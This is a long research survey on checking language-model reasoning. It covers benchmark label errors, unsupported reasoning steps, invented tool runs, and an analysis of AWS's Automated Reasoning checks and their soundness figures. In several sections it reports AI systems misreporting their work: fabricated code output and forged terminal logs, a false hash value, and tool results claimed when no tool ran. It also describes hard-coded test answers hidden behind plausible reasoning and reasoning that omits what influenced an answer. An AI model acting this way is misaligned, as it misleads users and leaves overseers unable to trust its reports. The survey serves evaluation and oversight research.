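Wrong reference answers are common. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of 498 BIRD examples and in 62.8% of 121 examples from a harder test, counting ambiguous questions as errors. They corrected a sample of 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 systems. One system's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first. A faulty reference can evidently cause good queries to be marked wrong, as well as bad ones to be marked right.

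A solver's search has limits too. Klopfenstein and colleagues allowed at most five rows per table, so they would have missed an error that appears only with six. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) makes the general point that a solver's guarantee covers only the cases it searched. The solver also could handle only about half of the 57 questions GPT-5 passed on the harder test. It found 8 queries that differed from the reference.

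A real user's question comes with no reference query, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out. As with formulas, we can still have the question translated twice and look for data on which the two versions disagree. *SQLoom* (2026) describes how to find such data: duplicate some rows, move values to the boundary of a condition, and add rows to related tables. For Ana's claim, that could mean two identical bills, covered costs just under €500, and a fourth bill.

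Software should build test databases and run queries on them, because language models are bad at imagining such tests. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a query that lacked an instruction to remove duplicates but passed because the test database contained no duplicates. The paper also reports that a language model asked to imagine a database that would expose errors, without running anything, wrongly rejected about 32% of correct queries.

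### Wrong steps on the way to a right answer

Chains of thought have the same problem. In the GRACE test, Pham and colleagues found that when a chain had at least one step that the supplied text did not support, it still reached the right answer 49.5% of the time. The share was 47.3% for logic exam questions and 51.6% for questions that combine facts from several passages.

The sample was deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in general. Not all the right answers were lucky, either. In the questions about combining facts, the most common error was a claim that no passage supported, a category that includes outside knowledge that may well be true. But an auditor who saw only the answers would have had no reason to look at any of these chains.

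Pham and colleagues also trained small models with a reward for right answers only. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, got much better at combining facts (its score rose from 17.7 to 39.1), but its share of supported steps fell from about 68% to 64%. Adding a reward for supported steps raised that share to about 74% and slightly improved the answers. Rewarding only answers had a smaller effect or none in the two larger models. The gain in supported steps may be somewhat overstated, because one of the two language models that scored the steps had also helped label the data behind the added reward.

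Running code provides a more exact way to judge steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, asked language models to predict what short Python programs would return. They also inserted print statements at several points in each program, had the models predict the printed values, and compared these predictions with a real run. One model, CodeReasoner-7B, got 85.6% of the final answers right but only 63.5% of the intermediate values.

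Many right answers came with wrong intermediate values, as the two percentages together show, although one counts programs and the other counts intermediate values. Suppose each program has the same number of print statements, and every intermediate value was wrong in the 14.4% of programs with a wrong final answer. Those programs would account for 14.4 points of the 36.5% of intermediate values that were wrong. The other 22 points would have to come from programs with a right final answer, so about a quarter of the intermediate values in those programs would be wrong.

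The researchers blame training that rewards a right answer no matter how the model reached it. When they also rewarded correct intermediate values, their own model got 91.6% of final answers and 80.7% of intermediate values right. A version rewarded only for final answers got 84.5% and 66.3%. All these models are small, and CodeReasoner-7B had not been trained to write out intermediate values, which may have lowered its score.

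None of this affects a pipeline in which an interpreter really runs the program. It matters when a language model only describes a run.

### Answers written into the code

In the other kind of misleading success, the program shown did not compute the answer. The simplest example is `print(800)`. Changing the inputs can expose it only if the correct payout also changes. In the table of altered claims, `print(800)` is right in every row except the last.

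In intermediate cases, the program calculates only part of the answer. The line `print(0.80 * 1000)` does the last step, but the language model has already excluded the Boston bill, added up the others and subtracted the excess. An auditor can confirm from this line that 80% of 1,000 is 800, but not that 1,000 was the right number.

A better test is to change one of the extracted facts and run the program again. If Ana's first bill rises by €100, the payout should rise by €80. This works only if the program reads the extracted facts. NSAR's sample program doesn't, so changing a fact would not change its output, even though the program does calculate its answer.

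A hard-coded answer can come with a convincing explanation. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, had language models repair faulty programs and showed them some of the tests the repair had to pass. A model can cheat by returning a table of the expected outputs for those tests, while its chain of thought describes a real search for the bug. Unseen tests would expose the table, but reading the chain of thought would not.

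The same researchers tested whether models' displayed reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to difficult science questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. A panel of language models judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases for Qwen3-8B and only 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

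### Runs that never happened

A language model can also report the output of a program that nobody ran. It may have no way to run code, or it may have one and not use it.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations and found several in which the model presented invented output as the result of executing code. Some users challenged such false claims, and others did not. Models also often gave the results of short code snippets without explaining how they got them. Those results were probably right, which makes it harder for users to notice that no program ran.

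Halstead and Westover told o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, to carry out an algorithm exactly as written because getting the correct result really mattered. They present its response as an example of a model claiming to have done work it had not done.

Newer systems that can run commands still have this problem. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reported that a command had produced the correct SHA-256 value, a kind of digital fingerprint, beginning `a390fd2a`. The real value began `ac73dc29`. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by coding assistants, lists 86 incidents in which an assistant claimed without evidence to have done something, and another 53 in which it forged evidence such as terminal logs. These counts come from collected incidents, so they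 don't show how often such failures happen.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied 13 older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In between 0% and 42.5% of the records, depending on the model, the model reported results although no tool had run.

The surrounding software caused much of the problem because it let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same message. When that happened, the software accepted the answer and never ran the tool. NSAR's prompt could lead to the same problem, since it calls for a final answer before any code has run.

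Scoring can hide these missing runs. On the same 306 records, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when software looked for words from a reference text, and 5.6% when Gurram checked the tool calls and the reported values. Three human annotators also missed some. They labelled 100 answers, and in eight cases the majority accepted a plausible result from a model that had run nothing. They could compare the answers only with a description of the task, which would not have included details such as the temperature the weather tool should return.

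In the contract study, too, language models presented their verdicts as the result of formal reasoning, but Z3 gave different verdicts on the same formulas.

### Comparing a described run with a real one

If a language model describes how a program would run, one can run the program and compare. *FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison possible. The language model plans a solution, writes a Prolog program, and then writes out the search that Prolog would perform, including dead ends. It bases its answer on this simulated search, so the program doesn't have to run.

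The researchers compare the two searches line by line, since each line of a Prolog search is one logical step. The score is 1 if they match completely. They also look for two specific mismatches between the program and the simulated search:

- A fact that appears in the search but not in the program counts as invented. Results that the model derives along the way, such as 11 from 5 + 6, are exempt.
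- A fact that appears in the program but not in the search counts as unused. Either the search was incomplete or the fact didn't belong in the program.

With four older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, the real and simulated searches matched better where accuracy was higher. On average, 4.1% of the relations in a program went unused when the answer was right and 7.7% when it was wrong. But the differences are too small to reveal much about a single answer.

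Only 67% of the programs ran, so the other third produced no real search to compare. When the researchers executed the code, it gave the right answer in only 47% of cases. A perfect simulation would therefore often have reproduced a wrong result.

Arakelyan and colleagues see a model's freedom to depart from the program as an advantage. For example, one of their questions, whether all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good, is hard to settle with strict rules, but a model can use common sense where the program falls short. This is a reasonable way to get more answers right, but when the model reaches the right answer by departing from the program, the program does not justify that answer, and an auditor cannot rely on it to check the model's reasoning.

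### Letting the software report the result

The remedy for invented runs is to keep the language model from writing the output itself. The surrounding software stops the model as soon as it has written the program, runs the program on the stored facts, logs the code, inputs and output, and then inserts the output into the answer. For Ana, the model might write "The insurer owes you €[payout]", and the software would fill in the number. Gurram also mentions systems that issue a signed receipt for each tool call, so that a claimed call without a receipt is easy to spot.

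This makes it easy to confirm that a program ran and what it returned. But a program that averages Ana's bills, or one that only runs `print(800)`, would produce an equally genuine log. The model can also misdescribe the number, for instance by writing that the €800 is for her treatment in Boston.

A tool can also run and return nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that returned an unusable result. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either stated a value that the result did not support or gave a false reason for not answering. This happened in 45.3% of cases where the tool returned "ok" but blacked out the value, and never when the tool returned an error.

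Requiring the model to label the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. Software that inserts the output directly would prevent the model from inventing a number, but it needs a similar check. Otherwise, Ana might read that the insurer owes her "€[REDACTED]", or see an outdated amount that looks normal.

Finally, a genuine run can use the wrong inputs. Gurram intercepted the first tool call in some tasks and changed one detail, such as replacing London with Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without such a change, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call produced no error message, the share rose by 44.7 percentage points. The log shows which city the tool received, but someone still has to compare it with the city in the question.

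## How many errors get through: Amazon's policy checker

Most of the experiments so far measured errors at one stage, such as extracting facts or translating rules. A company that puts one of these systems between a chatbot and its customers needs to know how many wrong answers get through all the stages. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has published such figures for Automated Reasoning checks, a service it has sold since August 2025. The service tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues (2026), nearly all of them at AWS, explain and test it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

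### From a policy document to a verdict

The system formalizes the policy before any customer asks a question. A language model reads the document section by section and writes variables and rules in a standard notation for solvers. Software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and drops duplicate rules. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. The company can review and correct these before using them, and the system then uses the same rules for every answer.

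When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions that use the policy's variables. For Ana, the premises would describe her bills, and the conclusion would be that the payout is €800. A solver compares the translations and tests each conclusion against the rules.

| Verdict | What it means |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the conclusion |
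| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion is consistent with the rules and premises but not entailed |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree (by default, all three must) |
| No translations | The text does not fit the policy's variables |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |

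Only a result of "Valid" counts as approval. The system checks the premises for contradictions before it tests the conclusion, so a payout the chatbot mentions can't pass just because the premises contradict each other.

An approval covers only the parts of the answer that the models translated. The AWS manual page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might pass if the policy has no variable for fake notes. If the chatbot tells Ana that the insurer owes her €800 and will pay by Friday, the system might likewise approve the amount and never check the date. The system lists the untranslated parts, but the company's own software has to act on them.

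The solver also assumes that the premises are true, and some of them can come from the chatbot. An and colleagues give the example "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", where the first half becomes a premise. Suppose Ana's policy covers emergencies abroad and the chatbot writes, "Since your treatment in Boston was an emergency, the insurer owes you €1,520." The amount follows from the rules and that premise, so the system can approve the answer even though nothing in Ana's file mentions an emergency.

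### A visit to the park

An and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission with credits, in multiples of five. Each credit costs $0.60 and is worth $1. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

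A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost after using credits | $32.50 | $9 for credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

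By this calculation she can get in with six cents to spare, so the chatbot is wrong. An and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the answer. Both models approved it because they assumed that the smaller discount would make credits a bad deal and didn't work out the price.

Automated Reasoning checks returned "Satisfiable", with one scenario in which the visitor uses credits and gets in and another in which she does not. That is enough to stop a false approval, and the scenarios point to what the chatbot missed. But strictly speaking, the verdict should have been "Invalid", because she asked whether she *can* visit. The formula describes a single visit and leaves the number of credits open. The system's logic has no symbol for "there is at least one", so it can't directly express that some number of credits would be enough.

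Whether the chatbot was wrong in this example also depends on how one reads the tax rule. If the tax applies to the full $38.125 admission instead of the $32.125 she spends, the total with credits is $35.94, and the chatbot was right.

### Ten false approvals

For the main test, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They used 377 correct answers and 186 that the system should not approve. Of these, 112 contradicted the document, 56 lacked a necessary condition, 4 combined contradictory conditions, and 14 responded to questions the document doesn't answer. Language models wrote the rules for each document, and nobody corrected them. The researchers ran all 563 items three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

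| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Incorrect answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

The headline result is a soundness rate of 99.4%. This is one minus the share of all decisions that are false approvals:

soundness rate = 1 − 10 / 1,689 = 99.4%

Two other measures look quite different. Precision is the share of approved answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the system approves:

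precision = 169 / 179 = 94.4%

recall = 169 / 1,131 = 14.9%

So 5.6% of the approvals were wrong, or about one in 18, and the system withheld approval from 85% of the correct answers.

In logic, a single false proof makes a system unsound. The soundness rate is only a frequency, and a system can raise it by approving fewer answers. On this test, a system that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 67%. A system that approved 179 answers at random would score about 96.5%, because about 59 of them would be wrong. Amazon's system made 10 false approvals instead of 59, which is a real achievement, but most of the difference between 67% and 99.4% comes from approving so few answers.

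LINC, the 2023 pipeline built on a theorem prover, shows the same effect. It had the best soundness rate in the comparison, 99.9%, with one false approval. But it approved only 75 correct answers and failed to formalize the text in 696 of the 1,689 decisions.

An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. They chose the measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of requests a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a false approval. At the rate in this test, a chatbot with 5,000 requests a day would produce about 30 false approvals daily. That figure is useful to the company, but a chatbot user who has just received an approved answer would be better served by the precision, which is the share of approved answers that are correct.

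Ten is also a small number to base a percentage on. If the decisions were independent, the true soundness rate could plausibly be from 98.9% to 99.7%, which extends below AWS's 99% target. Three runs on the same item are unlikely to be independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

### How the mix of answers changes the result

Precision depends on the chatbot as well as the checker. Write *p* for the share of the chatbot's answers that are correct, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of incorrect answers that the system approves, which was 10 out of 558, or 1.8%. Then

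precision = *p r* / (*p r* + (1 − *p*) *f*).

The table applies the measured values of *r* and *f* to 10,000 answers from better and worse chatbots.

| Share of answers that are correct | Approved | Falsely approved | Soundness rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,363 | 18 | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| 67% (as in the test) | 1,060 | 59 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 837 | 90 | 99.1% | 89.3% |
| 20% | 442 | 143 | 98.6% | 67.6% |

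About one approval in 76 is wrong with the best of these chatbots and about one in three with the worst, even though the checker is the same and its soundness rate falls by barely a point. A company might well see the higher rate of wrong approvals if it used the checker only for questions that are hard for its chatbot.

In every row, the share of wrong answers is lower among approved answers than among all answers. In the first row, it is 1.3% rather than 10%. But the checker approves only 14% of answers in that row, and the company has to revise the rest, pass them to an employee or send them out unapproved.

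These figures assume that *r* and *f* are the same for every chatbot, which is doubtful. An and colleagues made most of their incorrect answers mechanically, by removing a condition, reversing a claim or merging contradictory conditions. They point out that language models may make different errors in practice. A chatbot's mistake could be harder to catch than a reversed "yes", or easier if it is unlike anything in the policy.

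The adapted test is not public either, so outsiders can't examine the ten false approvals or check the labels. Label errors were common in the public collections that researchers have audited, such as FOLIO. People often accept answers that rely on unstated assumptions, as the labels for the confidentiality agreements showed, so some of the 962 rejections may also be defensible.

### What the solver adds and what agreement adds

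The system uses a solver and requires several translations to agree. An and colleagues also tested it with a single translation, and tested language models that judged each answer directly from the document.

| Method | Correct answers approved | False approvals | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Solver, two of three translations agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
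| Solver, all three agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |

With one translation, the solver did about as well as the three judges. It made three fewer false approvals but approved 49 fewer correct answers. The increase from 98.4% to 99.4% came from requiring agreement, which removed 17 false approvals but also 148 correct ones.

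Much of that improvement may come from approving fewer answers. With one translation, the system approved 344 answers, 27 of them wrong. Requiring agreement cut this to 179 approvals, 10 of them wrong. Randomly discarding approvals until 179 remained would have left about 14 wrong ones, and a difference of four could easily be chance. The same random cut would remove more than half of the three judges' approvals and also leave about 14 false ones. Their soundness rate would then be 99.2%, which meets AWS's target too.

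For many companies, the single judge with extended thinking might be the better choice. It approved almost four times as many correct answers as Amazon's full system, and its precision was only 1.7 points lower. The judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer a leading model.

Part of the benefit may come from the formal rules rather than the solver. In a smaller comparison, An and colleagues gave the three judges the rules instead of the original document, with no solver. False approvals fell from 26 to 18, and correct approvals fell from 304 to 259. When the judges had both the rules and the document, false approvals rose to 37.

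A solver has advantages that these counts leave out. It returns the rules behind a verdict, and it always gives the same verdict for the same formulas. Language-model judges can be less consistent. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) ran two of them five times on a difficult set of policy decisions. GPT-5.5 changed its verdict at least once on 37% of the items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%. Amazon's system can also vary, because language models write its formulas. Mazza and Levi, who work for the company Plurai, propose a rival design in which ordinary code combines small models' answers to narrow questions. They argue that a solver's formulas can't express some common features of real policies, such as a check that must be repeated for each relevant passage of a conversation.

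Agreement between translations can't rule out an error that the translators share, and AWS researchers have measured this on their own security rules. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) had language models write several formulas for each rule. For the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated," some translations accept any valid credentials, while others also require proof that the sender is allowed to make payments. If industry standards require that proof, the first reading lets violations through, no matter how many models produce it. Picking the most common formula gave an unsafe result in 5 of 20 cases that experts reviewed.

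Acar and Goldweber instead rank the formulas from strict to lenient. A language model then decides, one step at a time, whether the extra cases that the next formula allows would still satisfy the rule. This gave a safe result in all 20 cases, but a check of 152 more rules found at least three unsafe results. By default, Automated Reasoning checks require all the translations to agree, which is stricter than a majority vote, so the 25% doesn't apply directly to them.

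### Correcting the rules by hand

The main test used rules that nobody had corrected, which is not how AWS recommends using the service. An and colleagues therefore did a small study of what human review adds, using Ryanair's refund policy. The 62 test items, 44 correct and 18 incorrect, were statements from the policy and questions and answers written by a language model and by three people.

| | Correct answers approved | False approvals | Soundness rate | Recall |
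|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
| After review | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 | 100% | 45.5% |

Review nearly doubled the number of correct answers that got through and eliminated both false approvals. This is encouraging, but only about a third of the test items were kept out of the review, so the reviewers may have used the rest to fix the same errors that the test then measured. Also, a system that falsely approves 15% of incorrect answers would have about a one-in-twenty chance of approving none of 18.

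The work took several hours for this one policy. Some of it concerned real ambiguities. For example, the policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't specify whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can claim one.

Other problems came from exceptions. One passage rules out a refund if the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, and a later passage makes an exception for passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The language model had turned these into two rules but left the exception out of the first:

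```
flight operated and passenger did not travel  →  no refund
airline denied boarding                       →  refund
```

For a passenger who was denied boarding, the rules contradict each other, so the system returned "Impossible" and listed both rules. A reviewer could then add the exception to the first rule. The system would return the same result for Ana's policy if one section excluded treatment abroad and another covered emergencies abroad. If the language model had missed the exception, the system would have found no contradiction and could have approved an answer that wrongly denied the refund.

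When Amazon announced the service, Rungta of AWS told a reporter that it takes "tons of work" to know whether the rules for a complex system are right, according to AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024).

### Revising until the checker approves

Low recall matters less if the chatbot can fix the answers that fail. An and colleagues tried this with policies from six businesses, after people had reviewed the rules. A language model used the system's feedback to rewrite each answer that had not passed. After three rounds, the share of approved answers had risen from 9% to 46%.

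Most of the gain came from "Satisfiable" answers, where the feedback shows which condition is missing. In the park example, a revised answer might be "Yes, if you buy 15 credits". The checker could approve this answer, which is also more helpful. Answers with ambiguous translations rarely improved, because the problem was often in the policy's variables rather than the answer.

The rise from 9% to 46% is based on the checker's own verdicts, however, so it shows only that more answers passed, and some of them may have been wrong. A language model could invent a premise to supply a missing condition, such as that Ana's treatment was an emergency. Every revision also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. If each check independently approved 1.8% of wrong answers, an answer that stayed wrong through ten revisions would have about an 18% chance of passing one of its 11 checks. Bad translations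 by the translator Herald passed an automatic judge in the same way.

An and colleagues ran a longer version on the ConditionalQA items, with up to ten revisions by Claude Sonnet 3.7. Their prompt told the model to stay consistent with the source and not to add background knowledge, which should discourage invented premises. The number of approved answers rose from 55 to 123. The panel of three language-model judges rejected about 43% of those 123, but this is weak evidence of errors, because the same kind of panel had rejected two-thirds of the correct answers in the main test.

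In this experiment, humans labeled only the 14 questions that the documents don't answer. Amazon's system eventually approved an answer to one of them. The panel of judges approved answers to nine when it supplied the feedback and decided when to stop, and three other automatic methods each approved answers to all 14. Repeated revision was clearly less likely to get a false approval from Amazon's system than from these alternatives. But one out of 14 is about 7%, and 14 questions are too few to tell whether revision raised the system's rate of false approvals above the original 1.8%.

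### "Up to 99%"

Before publishing any of these results, AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). In a longer post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), it also promised "provable assurance" in detecting invented content. Neither announcement defines accuracy or identifies a test. The first version of the research paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), appeared three months later with the same title as the final version.

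| What "99% accuracy" could mean | Result in the main test |
|---|---|
| The checker's decision to approve or not is right | 42% |
| The checker approves a correct answer | 14.9% |
| An approved answer is correct | 94.4% |
| A decision is not a false approval | 99.4% |

A reader would probably take "accuracy at detecting correct responses" to mean the first or second of these measures, but only the last reaches 99%. Approving every answer would have scored 67% on the first measure. The words "up to" allow for better results elsewhere, and in the airline study all 20 approvals were correct after human review. But even there, the system approved fewer than half of the correct answers.

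AWS is more careful in its manual, where *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that the translation step uses language models and "may contain errors", while the solver's step is mathematically sound if the translation is right. But the same page advises customers to serve answers marked "Valid" and to log the supporting rules as "mathematically verifiable proof of validity". Those rules do prove something about the formulas, but there was presumably also a proof of this kind for the wrong answer in each of the ten false approvals.

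In December 2026, AWS extended the approach to AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes the service, which is still in preview. A language model drafts the rules, people approve them, and the service checks each tool call and blocks those that break a rule. This should be easier than checking a chatbot, because a tool call already consists of named fields and values. That leaves less ordinary language to translate for each decision, although the rules still come from documents.

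When AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, introduced the service, he said that an agent that goes wrong in 0.1% of steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). By the same calculation, if Automated Reasoning checks give false approvals in 0.6% of decisions, as in the main test, the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one is about 0.3%.

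## Whether people can find the remaining errors

Amazon's ten false approvals presumably came with supporting rules that someone could have compared with the policy. An output like this contains what a reviewer needs to find the error, but it is checkable in practice only if reviewers find most of the errors in the time they have. Only experiments with people can show whether they do.

### What an auditor has to do

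| Task | In Ana's claim | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each fact with the source | Look up the amount and place on each bill | Careful reading |
| Look for missing facts | Read the whole policy for exclusions and limits | Knowledge of insurance |
| Read the program | See whether it subtracts the excess before taking 80% | Programming |
| Judge whether it answers the question | Decide whether the excess applies once or to each bill | Knowledge of insurance, and enough programming to see what the program does |

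Few people can both read code and tell whether it applies the right rule. A programmer would find nothing odd about `0.80 * covered - 500`, which subtracts the excess after taking 80%. A clerk who knows that the excess comes off first may not be able to read the line.

Expertise doesn't prevent mistakes either. The VeriCoT paper calls a claim about Charlie's age contradicted when it is only undetermined, and the two annotators of the confidentiality agreements agreed on only 81% of the labels.

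### Comparing facts with the source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested people on something close to the first task. Participants reviewed facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the facts they saw were wrong, because the researchers had the model write plausible false ones. To check the facts, each participant had either the full article, the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant, or a language model's explanation of the fact.

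People worked faster with the paragraphs or the explanation than with the full article. They were about as accurate with the paragraphs as with the article, but with the explanations they accepted more facts and missed more of the errors. The model had been prompted to justify each fact, right or wrong, so many of its explanations gave reasons for believing false statements.

This is encouraging for pipelines that link each fact to a passage, but the test left out the harder task of noticing that a fact is missing. Every article contained an answer to every question. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who read retrieved passages were more likely to miss key information than people who searched the full text.

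Some of the planted errors were also large, such as Alberta instead of Scotland. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) tested much smaller ones. Sixty people compared summaries of basketball games with tables of statistics, and in the faulty summaries one number was off by at most two. For half of the summaries, participants could point at any number to see which table entry it came from. These links reduced the time per summary by 20% and made people 5% more confident, but people did not find errors more often with them.

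*Traceable Text* (2024) reported a better result with links from phrases in a summary to passages in the source. Readers answered more questions correctly with the links, though the improvement was statistically significant only when the summary contained invented content, which is when links matter most. Together, the two studies suggest that links save time and sometimes also help readers catch errors.

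### Following the reasoning

Writing reasoning as a program is supposed to make it easier to check than ordinary sentences. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with 125 undergraduates. Each student reviewed ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, nine of which contained a planted error, and had to name the wrong step.

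| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive chain of thought | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive program steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The interactive formats also placed the problem beside the solution, summarized the key numbers and gave each variable its own color, so the fairest test of code compares the interactive program with the interactive chain of thought. The program led by about two points in correct verdicts, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement over plain text therefore probably came from the layout.

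The verdicts are hard to interpret because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any group's average. Identifying the wrong step is a better measure. With program steps, students did so about 80% of the time, in solutions of only four to seven steps. (The paper gives exactly the same test statistic for verdicts, wrong steps and times, which is almost certainly a copying error, but its separate comparisons between pairs of formats do differ.)

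The participants also had an easier source to check than most auditors do. An arithmetic problem is a few sentences long, so they didn't have to search a long document for relevant facts.

### Reading code and queries

Data analysts have to check the data as well as the code. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) describes a study in which 22 people at a software company reviewed analyses written by an AI system. All the code ran, but eight of the ten analyses were wrong. Participants could see the code, a plain-language explanation, the original data and tables of intermediate results.

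The study was meant to observe how people work, so it gives no detection rate, but its counts allow a rough estimate. Participants noticed a possible problem in 34 of 52 reviews. At least two of those 34 reviews were of a correct analysis, so participants noticed nothing in at least 7 of the 39 reviews of wrong analyses, even though a practice task had shown them that the AI could make mistakes.

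In 41 of the 52 reviews, people began with the AI's procedure rather than the data. This can make some errors harder to spot. When someone asked for the five best-rated Nivea products, the program left out everything under the brand name "Nivea Men". The code looks reasonable on its own, and one participant caught the mistake by opening the product table and finding the second brand.

The AI's procedure can also mislead a careful reviewer. Another participant used the explanation and code to work out what the result should be, and took its match with the actual result as confirmation. But the code counted returned units when the question was about distinct products, so the participant had only repeated the AI's mistake.

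Some participants who didn't know Python managed by relating the steps to database queries or spreadsheets. People with no such background have a harder time. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI-written analyses of sales data. The reviewers saw the code only as a plain-language description, which the researchers had checked and corrected where necessary. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the best three reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

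No flaw was caught by everyone, and people missed some serious ones entirely. They were better at noticing incorrect steps than omitted ones. For example, most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although it is common knowledge in marketing that holidays affect sales.

In a follow-up with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the descriptions into numbered steps. This clearly helped people notice only one flaw. The AI was supposed to test prices between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this with numbered steps, compared with five of ten in the original survey. When they also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine people noticed it.

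Finding an error is also easier than fixing it. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), 26 people with varying knowledge of SQL tried to repair queries they knew were wrong. They succeeded 56% of the time overall, but only 30% with hard queries. A step-by-step explanation, a diagram and a chatbot made no significant difference, although most participants said the explanation helped them locate errors.

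People may find errors more easily from intermediate results than from a finished answer. *IntelliExplain* (2024) describes non-professional programmers who asked a chatbot to simulate running its code. The chatbot sometimes made up the final result, but the programmers could still find mistakes by going through the steps. Pipelines with a real interpreter can show the actual intermediate values, such as Ana's covered total of €1,500.

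### Judging a set of rules

Reviewing a reusable set of rules is different because the reviewer has to consider every case the rules might apply to. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 people on this, 13 of whom were familiar with formal logic. Each participant saw 30 sets of rules for a team's movements in a simple game of capture the flag, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey all the rules.

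Participants were right 45% of the time. Guessing at random would have scored 33%, but half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved everything would have scored about 50%. Most of their judgments were right for valid rules but wrong for rules that allowed a loss. In an insurer's system, that would mean approving rules that pay some customers the wrong amount.

Siu and colleagues displayed the rules as formulas, decision trees or indented English sentences. People preferred the English but were no more accurate with it. They seem to struggle with working out what the rules allow rather than with reading the symbols. Participants familiar with formal logic did somewhat better, but were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The sets of rules were also "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system", Siu told MIT News.

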